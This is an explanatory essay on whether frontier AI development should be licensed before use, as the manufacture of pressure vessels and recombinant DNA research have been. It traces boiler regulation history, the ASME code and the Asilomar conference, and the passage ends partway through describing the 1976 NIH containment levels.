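# Licensing the Development of Hazardous Technologies as a Model for AI Regulation

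## What it means to license development rather than use

Development-stage licensing requires people to get official permission before they design, build or experiment with something hazardous. Most safety law applies later, to the sale or use of a product. But some things can do harm before then. A boiler can burst during its first test, and a microbe can infect the person studying it. Governments have therefore controlled the manufacture of pressure vessels (closed containers, such as boilers and gas cylinders, that hold fluid under pressure) and research with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources). Over the past decade, lawyers, politicians and AI researchers have debated whether the makers of the most capable AI models should need the same kind of permission.

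### Where a rule can act

A hazardous technology usually starts as research, when nobody knows what will work. Designers then choose a form, and builders construct it. For an AI model, training takes the place of construction. Testing comes next, followed by release, when the maker sells or publishes the technology, and finally use. The order is looser in practice, because designers go back to work after a failed test and makers keep changing products that customers already own.

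Cars are licensed for use and approved for sale, but most of their development needs no permission. A driving licence governs use and depends on the driver's skill, not on how the car was built. Type approval governs the design. In the European Union and many other places, a manufacturer must satisfy an authority that a new model meets the technical rules before putting it on the market. The manufacturer can still design any engine, build a prototype and crash-test it on a private track without the authority's consent. A development licence would require consent before the prototype was built. Few people would see the need for one, since a prototype on a private track endangers almost nobody outside the site.

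### Kinds of rule

A government that wants a technology to be safer has several kinds of rule to choose from, and many regimes combine them.

| Rule | What it demands | When it acts | Example from motoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Get permission first and keep to its conditions; the authority can withdraw it | Before the activity starts, and for as long as it goes on | A driving licence |
| Approval | Give a regulator evidence of safety and wait for it to accept | Between one stage and the next | Type approval of a new model |
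| Registration | Tell the authority, without waiting for consent | Before or during the activity | Notice that a car has changed hands |
| Technical standard | Meet a written specification | At whatever stage the law or a contract applies it | Required braking performance |
| Liability | Pay for harm | After the harm | Damages for a crash that faulty brakes caused |
| Ban | Do not do it at all | At all times | The ban on leaded petrol |

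Writers on AI often use "licence" and "approval" interchangeably, and the two do overlap, but Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval more narrowly. Their model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. Under their definition, a regulator requires a firm to carry out tests before it goes on to some further activity, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The regulator can both demand tests and refuse permission, and each power strengthens the other. A firm that expects a stricter judge than itself will test more than it otherwise would, and most of the system's cost lies in those tests rather than in the official decision. Other rules give the regulator only one of these powers. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, since revoked, required developers of certain AI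 models to report test results to the government, but gave no official the power to hold a model back because of those results.

Registration can also gradually become licensing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches such a path for training runs, the large computations that produce AI models. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run. Later they might have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, and in time a regulator might have to approve particular runs in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The paperwork might be much the same at each step, but the steps would differ in whether the company has to wait for a decision and whether the regulator can refuse.

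Under liability law, courts can act only once someone has suffered harm and sued, though the prospect of paying damages may make a company careful beforehand. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Gregory Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, traces support for licences to the worry that some AI harms could be too severe to leave to a rule that applies only afterwards. Fines for breaking a safety standard share part of that weakness, because they punish a breach that has already happened, whereas a licence is meant to prevent one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors came from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, ranks voluntary certification as the least strict option, followed by a supervisory authority with power to investigate and fine, and then a licence.

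The terms "licensing" and "registration" are not used consistently. Smith describes a licensing system as one in which developers "register with a government body", although the body would then impose conditions on how they train and deploy their models. A regime's name is therefore a poor guide to its strictness, and a safer test is whether the activity may begin before the authority has replied.

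### What a licence can attach to

Anderljung and colleagues note in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity that carries it out. A finer division is useful because existing regimes license four different things: organisations, facilities, designs and individual projects.

A bank's licence belongs to the organisation. The authority judges whether the firm is fit to do a certain kind of business, and the firm may then do much of it without asking again. An AI regulator using this model would license a company to develop advanced models in general. The regulator would make one large decision and could revoke the licence for misconduct, but a company in good standing could begin a dangerous project without a fresh review.

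A nuclear power station needs a licence as a facility. The nearest equivalent in AI is the data centre, the building full of specialised chips where a company trains its models. A facility licence is well suited to requirements about physical security and containment, but it does not by itself determine which models the company may train there.

Type approval applies to a design, and so does the approval of medicines, where Carpenter and Ezell find that the regulated unit is "the molecule even more than the firm". This works well when the object stays the same after the regulator examines it, as a molecule does. An AI model is easier to alter, so a regulator would have to decide how much change makes it a new model.

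Finally, permission can cover a single project, such as a rocket launch or, in AI, one training run. This gives the regulator the closest control, but requires a decision on every project, which may cause delays.

One regime can use several of these at once. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centres that OpenAI uses, and OpenAI would need a second licence to develop a model in one of them and a third to offer the finished model to customers. Smith also considers simpler schemes. A government could issue one licence before development starts and attach conditions to everything that follows. Or it could require a licence only for deployment, but refuse it to any developer that had trained its model unsafely. This last scheme would influence development without forbidding any of it in advance, but a developer that never sought to deploy its model would not need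 a licence.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. To build one, a developer first buys or rents thousands of advanced chips in large clusters, often through a cloud company.

The training run comes next. The model starts as a structure filled with random numbers, which engineers call weights. A language model usually learns first to predict the next piece of text. The computer works through an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the weights to improve the predictions, and the model develops abilities such as writing software or solving mathematical problems along the way. The resulting weights are in effect the model, so anyone who copies them has it. Developers then usually train the model further to shape its behaviour, for example by having people rate its answers.

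Regulators are interested in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because they can set a threshold in advance. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a very large amount of compute could serve as a first test of which models to regulate. They mentioned 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which may have been more than any developer had used by then. They added that the test would need refining, since better data and algorithms also make models more capable.

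Next the developer evaluates the model, measuring what it can do and looking for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Outside specialists may attack it to find its faults, a practice called red-teaming. OpenAI spent more than six months on this kind of work between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it in March 2023. A developer's own staff may also start using the model during this time. This internal deployment can begin well before any public release, or happen without one. The developer can release the model in two main ways. It can keep the weights and let customers use the model through a website or an API (a connection for other companies' software), or it can publish the weights for anyone to download and modify.

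Designing, training and evaluating a model are plainly development. Buying chips is preparation for development, though a licence for the data centre would apply there too. Internal deployment is harder to classify. Staff who rely on the model are using it, but the public has not received anything and no rule about release has applied. Anderljung and colleagues say that small-scale testing and internal use blur the line, and that a developer may never intend to release some models, but may keep them to produce inventions that it sells in other ways. Internal deployment counts as development here because it happens before release and a rule for released products would miss it.

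The reach of a licensing scheme depends on which stages require approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) applies approval regulation to AI at training, the release of weights and access through an API. A company that trained a model and used it only internally would need approval just for training.

The line between development and use remains unclear after release. Customers can fine-tune a model (train it a little more on their own data) or connect it to search engines, calculators and other software. Either change can give the model abilities that nobody measured during evaluation. Car owners can also fit a bigger engine after purchase, but changing a model this way doesn't require changing any hardware.

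### How the comparison entered the AI debate

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, set out many of the issues in this debate in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an article for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* (Scherer, 2016). He compared AI with major twentieth-century hazards such as nuclear technology, industrial pollution and mass-produced goods. Those required expensive facilities and on-site workers, so regulators could easily find out who was creating a risk and where.

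Scherer argued that AI research lacked that visibility for four reasons. It could be discreet, since it needed little infrastructure, and diffuse, since collaborators could live far apart. It was discrete, meaning that people who had never coordinated could each make a component. And it was opaque, because outsiders might be unable to see how the result worked. Scherer gave the example of scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. On one day in April 2015, nine people made nineteen changes to it, and those who gave a location were in four countries.

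Scherer did not conclude that regulation was hopeless. Large companies were already investing heavily in AI, and if computing power turned out to be crucial, the most important work might be done by the same kind of large, visible organisations that had produced earlier hazards. For frontier models, this forecast has proved more accurate than the picture of programmers in garages. Eight years later, Smith took it for granted that a developer needs a cluster of thousands of leading chips.

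Scherer proposed a law milder than licensing. A new agency would examine AI systems and certify the safe ones, but it could not ban the rest. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence to win damages. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would be liable without proof of fault, and the victim could recover the whole sum from any one of them. The law would cover development through its rules for testing before certification. The agency would require a closed testing environment, and might for instance exclude networked computers, robots, or systems above a certain level of computing power. A developer that followed these rules would avoid the stricter liability during testing. Ignoring them would not be prohibited, but the developer would be strictly liable for any harm the system caused.

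The idea of licensing AI reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Oversight of AI* (2023), Senator Lindsey Graham remarked that nobody can just decide to build a nuclear power plant, because a commission governs the construction and issues the licence. He asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether AI tools should need licences too. Altman agreed, and later proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. The word "effort" suggests that the licence would cover development. But the tests Altman then described were ones a model would have to pass before deployment, so it was unclear whether a company would need the licence before training or only before release.

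The other two witnesses' positions were clearer. Gary Marcus, a professor and AI researcher, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before "widespread deployment", which is approval at release. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses. According to the official US Senate record, she said AI should be regulated "at the point of risk", which she described as the point where technology meets society. When Graham pressed her on licences, she conceded that some tools might need one.

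Others besides Altman called for licences in 2023. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how approval regulation for AI might work, quotes Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, telling the Senate that "we need a licensing regime". It also cites a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that would make licences depend on risk management, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. But when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, Fortune (2025) contrasted his earlier call for a licensing agency with his new request for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

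The 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues specified which stage would be licensed more clearly than the hearings did. It treated a licence to deploy and a licence to develop as separate proposals, and conceded that deployment licences had far more precedent. It said approval during development was "less common" and tended to appear where a project needed heavy investment or where someone possessed a dangerous object. It gave two American examples. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and fly under restrictions. The Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins to register with the government, undergo security assessments, follow handling rules and accept inspections.

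Pressure vessels and recombinant DNA do not appear in that passage, but boilers have since appeared in the AI literature. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review article, looks to the industrial revolution for lessons on regulating AI.

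## How pressure vessels are regulated before they are used

A pressure vessel is dangerous because of the energy in the fluid it holds, whatever its owner uses it for. Air at 2 megapascals (MPa), about twenty times atmospheric pressure, pushes on each end of a steel cylinder one metre across with a force of about 1.6 million newtons, the weight of some 160 tonnes. The force is the same whether the cylinder serves a paint shop, a hospital or a brewery. If the steel tears, the air expands almost instantly and throws the pieces outwards. A boiler adds a further danger, because its water is far above its normal boiling point and stays liquid only under pressure. When a boiler bursts at 2 MPa, about a fifth of the water flashes into steam, which takes up more than a thousand times the space it did as water.

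A pressure vessel is dangerous from the first time anyone fills it, usually during a test at the factory. CheCalc's *Pressure Vessel Design*, an engineering guide updated in May 2026, explains that American rules allow a test with gas only where water is impractical. Water hardly compresses, so it stores far less energy than a gas at the same pressure. A manufacturer that tests with gas must use a lower pressure and keep people out of the blast zone.

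### The thickness of the wall

Most American pressure vessels follow the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, a set of technical standards that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes. ASME's *BPVC Section VIII* (2025), the current edition of the part on ordinary vessels, covers any vessel whose wall must withstand more than 15 pounds per square inch (about one atmosphere) above normal air pressure, whether the pressure acts from the inside or from the outside. For a cylinder whose wall is thin compared with its radius, the code gives this formula:

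*t* = *PR* / (*SE* − 0.6*P*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| *t* | Minimum thickness of the wall | To be calculated |
| *P* | Pressure the vessel must hold, above that of the air outside | 2 MPa |
| *R* | Inside radius | 500 mm |
| *S* | Highest stress the code allows in this steel at its working temperature | 138 MPa |
| *E* | Joint efficiency, a fraction that allows for weakness in the welded seam | 0.85 |

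The formula comes from a balance of forces. If the cylinder is divided lengthwise into two halves, the pressure pushes them apart with a force of 2*PR* on each millimetre of length. The wall resists on both sides, with a force of 2*t* times the stress in the steel, so the stress must be *PR*/*t*. Setting this equal to the permitted stress, *SE*, gives a thickness of *PR*/*SE*, or 8.5 mm. The extra term, 0.6*P*, accounts for the stress being slightly higher at the inner surface than in the middle of the wall, and brings *t* to 1,000 divided by 116.1, or about 8.6 mm. Since carbon steel rusts, a designer might add 3 mm and then order the next standard plate, 12 mm thick.

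The value of *E* depends on how much of the weld the manufacturer X-rays. According to CIS's *Internal pressure design calculation of cylinders*, a tool from a German engineering firm, *E* is generally 0.7 without X-rays, 0.85 with spot checks and 1 with a full examination. The example vessel would need 10.5 mm of steel without X-rays and 7.3 mm with a full examination. A manufacturer can therefore save steel by producing better evidence about its welds.

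CIS takes the formula from the 2021 edition of the code, and CheCalc's newer guide uses the same one. CEI's *What's New in ASME Section VIII 2025* lists many changes in the current edition, including new flange rules and renumbered paragraphs, but none to this formula or the pressure test.

The value of *S* includes the design margin. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Pressure Vessel Plates, Carbon Steel* requires a common grade of vessel steel to have a tensile strength (the stress at which it breaks when pulled) of at least 485 MPa. Dividing that by a margin of 3.5 gives an *S* of 138 MPa. The code also keeps *S* below two-thirds of the stress at which the steel begins to stretch permanently, but for this steel at moderate temperatures the limit based on tensile strength is stricter.

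The margin of 3.5, which isn't derived from theory, allows for poor plate, hidden cracks, careless operation and whatever else the calculation leaves out. Engineers have lowered it as their knowledge improved. ASME used a margin of 4 until 1999, when it issued the change described in The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000). With the old margin, the wall in the example would be 9.8 mm thick. Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) mentions proposals to lower the margin to as little as 1.8 in an alternative part of the code, with matching changes to design and construction requirements. The European standard already divides tensile strength by only 2.4, and would allow a wall about 7 mm thick.

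Inspectors can check a pressure vessel's design against a definite formula and safety margin before the vessel is built. People disagree about whether AI developers could have anything comparable.

### From the drawing to the stamp

The steel must be listed in the code, because the code gives a value of *S* only for listed materials. ASME can approve a new material or method between editions by issuing a "code case". The plate comes with the mill's record of its strength and chemistry, and the factory preserves the plate's markings so that an inspector can trace it.

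Section IX of the code covers welding. The manufacturer writes a procedure for each kind of weld, makes a sample, and tests pieces of it by bending them or pulling them apart. Each welder must also pass a test. The latest revisions to these rules became mandatory for new qualifications on 1 January 2026 (Sperko, 2025, *Summary of Changes to ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Section IX*).

The manufacturer needs a certificate from ASME. To get one, it must show a review team its quality manual and demonstrate that the factory follows it. It must also hire an authorised inspection agency, usually an insurer. The agency's inspector checks the calculations, the plate and the welders' qualifications. The inspector also examines the vessel at agreed points during fabrication, because some seams cannot be seen once the ends are on. A firm therefore cannot normally build a vessel by itself and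 ask for approval afterwards.

The manufacturer then tests the vessel by filling it with water at 1.3 times its maximum working pressure, or more if the vessel will work at a temperature that weakens the steel. In the example, the test pressure would be at least 2.6 MPa. The shell should not burst below about 7 MPa, so the test can expose leaks and gross mistakes but does not prove that the vessel has its full safety margin. To check the margin, the inspector has to rely on the calculation and on the records of the steel and the welds.

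If the vessel passes, the manufacturer stamps it with ASME's mark and the vessel's rated pressure, and signs a data report together with the inspector. The manufacturer usually registers the vessel by filing a copy with the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an association of the chief inspectors of American states and cities and Canadian provinces. Most American jurisdictions require this registration before installation. The board has registered more than 45 million reports since 1921. Inspectors from the state or an insurer then periodically check the vessel for corrosion and cracks. If the 12 mm wall in the example thins to less than 8.6 mm, the owner must repair the vessel, lower its pressure or retire it.

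In practice, the American system licenses the manufacturer and approves each finished vessel. State law generally forbids people to install or operate a vessel without the stamp, but no official has to accept the drawings of an ordinary vessel before work begins. The rules still affect development, because a firm that ignores them at the start cannot get the finished vessel stamped.

### Places where someone else must accept the design

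Canada goes further by having provincial authorities review vessel designs. A manufacturer sends its drawings and calculations to the authority in the province where the vessel will operate. If the authority's engineers accept the design, they give it a Canadian Registration Number, normally before fabrication starts. Each province runs its own register, so a design for sale across the country may need several approvals, although later provinces often rely on an earlier province's review.

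Australia's model work safety regulations, which most of its states have adopted, also require designs for many kinds of pressure equipment to be registered. The designer must first obtain a statement from a verifier who had no part in the design. The regulator can therefore rely on a private engineer's check, whereas a Canadian province does more of the checking itself. Australian owners must also register each of the more hazardous vessels individually.

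The European Union's Pressure Equipment Directive sorts vessels into four categories by pressure, volume and contents. Manufacturers can assess vessels in the lowest category themselves. For higher categories they need a notified body, a private or public organisation that a member state has authorised to assess vessels. The body may examine a design, test a sample, inspect each vessel or audit the manufacturer's quality system, depending on the category and the procedure the manufacturer chooses. An air tank two metres long with the dimensions in the example would fall in the highest category. European law contains only general safety requirements. A manufacturer that follows the official European standard is presumed to have met them, but it may use another method if it can show that the result is safe.

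### The French rules of the 1820s

All these systems grew out of the steam boiler. James Watt kept his engines close to atmospheric pressure because he feared explosions, but his patent expired in 1800 and other engineers soon built high-pressure engines that did more work with less fuel. Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, tells this history in an article reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers fitted boilers with safety valves and with lead plugs that melted if the boiler overheated, yet explosions kept increasing. The engineers did not understand how steam built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it. They also assumed that operators would be conscientious, but many had little training and their employers gained by overriding the safety devices. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) describes decades in which designers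 learned mainly from accidents.

France regulated its boilers before one had exploded there. In *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, a background paper for the World Bank, the historian Fressoz attributes this partly to France's late adoption of steam engines. France had only about two hundred around 1820, so a rule for new ones affected few people. Britain already had thousands, so Parliament would have had to either condemn existing boilers or exempt them, and exempting them would have been unfair to anyone buying a new one.

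In 1823 the French interior minister, who had heard of explosions abroad, decided to ban high-pressure engines near homes. Industrialists objected, and the Academy of Sciences devised a compromise. Each boiler would have a safety valve that workers could not reach, and metal plates that melted at the temperature corresponding to the maximum pressure. A government mining engineer in each district would stamp these parts and inspect the boiler every year. In 1828 an official circular added a formula for the thickness of the wall:

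*t* = 0.018*d*(*n* − 1) + 3

Here *d* is the boiler's diameter and *n* its working pressure in atmospheres. Fressoz knows of no earlier equation that set the legally required shape of a technical object. The French used a safety margin of ten because they expected boilers to wear out and did not count on owners to maintain them. Such a margin for wrought iron is consistent with measuring *d* in centimetres and *t* in millimetres. If those are the units, the cylinder in the earlier example would have needed a wall almost 40 mm thick.

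The rules had critics from the start. An industrial society in Mulhouse refused to apply them strictly because nobody could check a locked valve for sticking. Another criticism, in an 1830 manual, was that owners who complied were safe from the law even though most accidents came from poor maintenance. In 1865 the government abolished the thickness rule and the annual visits by mining engineers.

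### The Steamboat Acts

The worst early boiler explosions in the United States happened on river steamboats. Senator Thomas Hart Benton helped defeat one bill to prevent them, remarking that he always asked whether the machinery was in good order before he boarded. But in April 1838, the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people, and Congress passed a steamboat safety law within months.

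The 1838 Act required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. The U.S. Congress told district judges to appoint inspectors who were "skilled and competent" and had no stake in making steam engines, but it did not tell the inspectors what to look for. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe a system that encouraged cursory inspections. An inspector's only income was the five dollars that the owner paid for each inspection, and a visual check without a pressure test was almost useless. Judges knew little about boilers, and the people who did often had a stake in building them. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

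In 1830 the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to study boiler explosions, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. A team led by the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache blew up test boilers in a quarry. It disproved the popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. It also showed that pumping water into a hot, nearly dry boiler lowered the pressure, though many people had believed that this made boilers burst. Only 500 separate copies of the report appeared, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents reprinted long extracts in 10,000 copies.

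Congress replaced most of the vague duties with specific ones in 1852. A boiler's working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Boilermakers had to use iron plate stamped with its quality, and each boat needed a locked safety valve and an adequate supply of water to the boiler. Engineers and pilots needed licences. The government began paying the inspectors, as western shipowners had wanted. Congress also barred officials from issuing papers to a passenger steamboat until it complied, so an owner needed official consent to run one.

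Enforcement still depended on local officials. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, badly overloaded and with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis, killing an estimated 1,700 people. The Steamboat Act of 1871 put inspection under a central authority, set uniform qualifications for inspectors and let inspectors limit the number of passengers. None of these laws covered boilers in factories.

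### Insurers as inspectors

For most of the nineteenth century, Britain left the safety of factory boilers to their owners. Explosions led to several official inquiries and many demands for action, as the historian Peter Bartrip recounts in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. But owners argued that inspection violated their property rights and that standards would go out of date. In the mid-1850s, a group of Manchester industrialists led by the engineer William Fairbairn set up what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association, because they feared that the government would act if they did not.

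The association offered its members regular visits from an engineer and advice on saving coal. It recommended a design margin of five, half the French figure. Fairbairn refused to sell insurance because he thought owners who could expect compensation would take less care. But few owners joined, and in 1859 the association's chief engineer left to help found an insurance company, which insured more than 10,000 boilers by 1865. According to Fressoz, it charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and 3 shillings to insure it. Competitors soon followed, and by the 1880s insurers covered about half of Britain's roughly 100,000 boilers.

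These insurers inspected a boiler five times a year, including once from the inside, while a French mining engineer inspected it once a year and only from the outside. The French mostly checked that the required devices were present, while the insurers tracked corrosion, suggested repairs and raised the premium as a boiler aged. The insurers also had a financial reason to take accidents seriously, since they paid for the damage. From 1882, owners had to report explosions so that officials could investigate them, but Parliament did not regulate industrial boilers until 1902.

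American insurers followed the British example. According to Design World, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company was founded the year after the *Sultana* disaster, and its inspectors set high standards. But Hartford had much less effect on national safety than its British counterparts because it attracted fewer customers. Its records show 365 boiler explosions across the country in 1897.

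### Brockton and the ASME code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 150. In December 1906 there was an explosion at another shoe factory, in nearby Lynn. Massachusetts responded in 1907 with legally binding rules for the construction of boilers. Other states began to write their own rules, so a boiler could be legal in one state and illegal in another.

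ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write a common code and issued it in 1914. The first edition was 114 pages, and by 2011 the code had grown to about 16,000. ASME could not make anyone follow the code, so it became binding only where a state or city adopted it. Inspectors also interpreted it differently, so in 1919 Carl Myers, the chief inspector of Ohio, met his counterparts from other places, and they founded the National Board to make inspection more uniform.

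The code is still a private standard that governments turn into law, and some writers on AI would like to copy this arrangement. Volunteers from manufacturers, users, insurers and government write it. Steven Roberts, who chaired the committee for Section VIII until June 2025, is an engineer at Shell. His *What's New for 2025 in ASME Section VIII?* covers changes to the section's scope, including the end of an exemption known as the six-inch rule. Jay Cameron, an engineer at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, sits on several ASME committees and is the lead author of *Highlights of Revisions to Reference Codes in the 2025 Edition of BPVC*. The committees therefore have expertise that few legislatures could match, but many members work for companies that must pay for any stricter rule.

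Governments keep some control. In 1943 the Boiler Code Committee invited every state and city that had adopted any part of the code to send a representative, and left the states to decide who was qualified to inspect. A state can also reject part of an ASME decision. When ASME reduced the design margin from 4 to 3.5, the permitted stress in many steels rose by about an eighth. The Indiana Rules Board refused to let owners of old, thinned vessels use the new figure to keep those vessels in service.

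Laws that adopt a code can also fall behind it. Federal pipeline regulations cite particular editions, and a new edition does not replace them automatically. In *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition*, Lower, Oland and Rose (2022) assessed for Oak Ridge National Laboratory whether a later edition was as safe as the ones cited in the regulations.

### How much of the improvement came from regulation

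The best evidence on the effect of a boiler law comes from the western rivers of the United States. In 1966 the historian John Burke described the Steamboat Acts as the gradual, enlightened replacement of a failed free market. Traffic grew about 55-fold between 1825 and 1860, so death counts alone are a poor measure of risk. Langlois and colleagues tested part of his account using estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled each year. The table shows averages of their annual rates.

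| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–31 | 48 | 344 |
| 1832–38 | 21 | 228 |
| 1839–45 | 10 | 78 |
| 1846–52 | 8 | 98 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

The explosion rate had fallen by more than four-fifths before the 1852 Act. Langlois and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for fleet age, crowding and this earlier trend. They found no significant effect from the 1838 Act and a large one from the 1852 Act. They calculate that explosions between 1853 and 1860 would have been two to three times as frequent if the earlier trend had continued. They think the compulsory pressure test was the most important part of the law.

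The estimate rests on only eight years after the Act, and other things changed around the same time. Glass gauges that showed the water level became practical around 1850. Many boats also acquired a separate pump that could feed the boiler at the dock, where most explosions happened. These changes could account for some of the sudden fall, but an effect this large is still good evidence that a specific, enforced law helped in a way that the vague law of 1838 had not.

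The death counts are less certain than the trend. The Commissioner of Patents counted 2,562 deaths in 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, while a later historian put the death toll at 3,270. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the Act, but the figures from Langlois and colleagues imply only about 240 on the western rivers in all of 1852.

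For factory boilers, the comparison between France and Britain is less flattering to state standards. In the 1860s France had had detailed rules for forty years and Britain had none, yet in both countries about 6 boilers in every 10,000 exploded each year. The rate for British boilers under an insurer's inspection was only about 2. Some of that difference may come from selection, because an insurer could turn away a bad boiler and careful owners may have been more willing to pay for inspection. The number of British boilers is also an estimate. Even so, the national rate fell from the 1870s as inspection spread, which would not have happened if insurers had merely picked out the safe boilers. Fressoz gives these annual figures for 1882 to 1892:

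| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

Boiler explosions in Britain killed about 70 people a year in the 1860s, more than 700 over the decade. In 1905 they killed 14, compared with 383 in the United States. Leveson attributes the British fall to the enforcement of high standards, mostly by insurance companies. Government may still have contributed, because the Manchester owners had organised themselves under the threat of a law. The high American toll had causes besides weak regulation. Many boilers there powered remote sawmills, which had cheap machinery and hardly any supervision.

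Catastrophic explosions of pressure vessels are now extremely rare, according to Safety in Engineering, but the ASME code's contribution is harder to measure because the code spread during decades when much else was changing. Steel replaced wrought iron, and welded seams that inspectors could X-ray replaced riveted ones. Electric motors and diesel engines replaced thousands of small steam engines, many of which had been in unskilled hands. The switch from steam would have reduced deaths even if the remaining boilers had become no safer.

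Regulation also influenced some of these technical changes. The French thickness rule made wide boilers expensive, and Fressoz thinks this encouraged the engineer Julien Belleville to develop a boiler in which the water ran through narrow tubes, which can hold the same pressure with much thinner walls. Belleville advertised his design as explosion-proof, and in the 1890s the Royal Navy chose it for its cruisers.

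## How recombinant DNA research is regulated

Boiler laws followed decades of explosions, and the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) describes most American rules on dangerous biology as largely reactions to accidents, crimes and outbreaks. Recombinant DNA is an exception because scientists who worked with it called for limits before it had hurt anyone. The rules that followed apply to the experiment itself, whether or not it leads to a product.

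DNA carries the instructions that cells use to make proteins. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different species. They often put the new piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own. The bacterium's descendants inherit the foreign gene and may make the protein it codes for, which is how drug companies now produce insulin. A bacterium that divides every half hour can have a million descendants in ten hours. This rapid growth makes the method useful, but it also means that a dangerous microbe could multiply after it escaped and, unlike a burst boiler, keep doing damage.

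### What scientists feared

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects *E. coli*, a common human gut bacterium. The next step would have been to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute case study, recounts that another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns, and Berg dropped the experiment after consulting colleagues. The worry was that the bacteria might settle in a laboratory worker's gut, spread to other people and give them cancer. Scientists also feared creating microbes that resisted antibiotics, made toxins or attacked crops.

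Nobody could calculate these risks the way an engineer calculates the stress in a boiler. Some biologists reasoned from natural selection that a microbe made in a laboratory would compete poorly outside it. Others imagined what might happen if gut bacteria changed worldwide. Assessing the risks properly required knowledge of viruses, bacteria and epidemics, which Grace thinks most of the molecular biologists involved probably lacked.

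The question became urgent in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. The scientists there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy set up a committee under Berg.

### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In a letter published in July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also advised caution about putting animal DNA into bacteria and called for an international meeting.

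The letter had no legal force, but Grace finds that scientists universally kept to the pause. Grace lists the cooperation of funding bodies and the risk of lawsuits or legislation among the things that seem to have helped. The pause was also short and covered only some experiments, so scientists gave up much less than they would have under an indefinite halt.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, put the attendance at 140 scientists and a handful of lawyers and journalists. The organisers doubted until the end that the scientists would agree on anything. The group recommended that research resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. It defined four levels of precaution, plus a class of experiments that nobody should do yet. James Watson, co-discoverer of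 DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but voted against the final document, as did Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method with Boyer.

### The Guidelines of 1976

In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the recommendations into detailed Guidelines that required two kinds of containment.

Physical containment keeps microbes inside the laboratory. The lowest of its four levels, P1, required good working habits in an ordinary laboratory. P2 added limits on access and cabinets for work that might throw droplets into the air. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inwards so that microbes would not drift out. P4 required a sealed facility that had airlocks and treated its waste. Staff there worked through gloves in closed cabinets and showered before they left.

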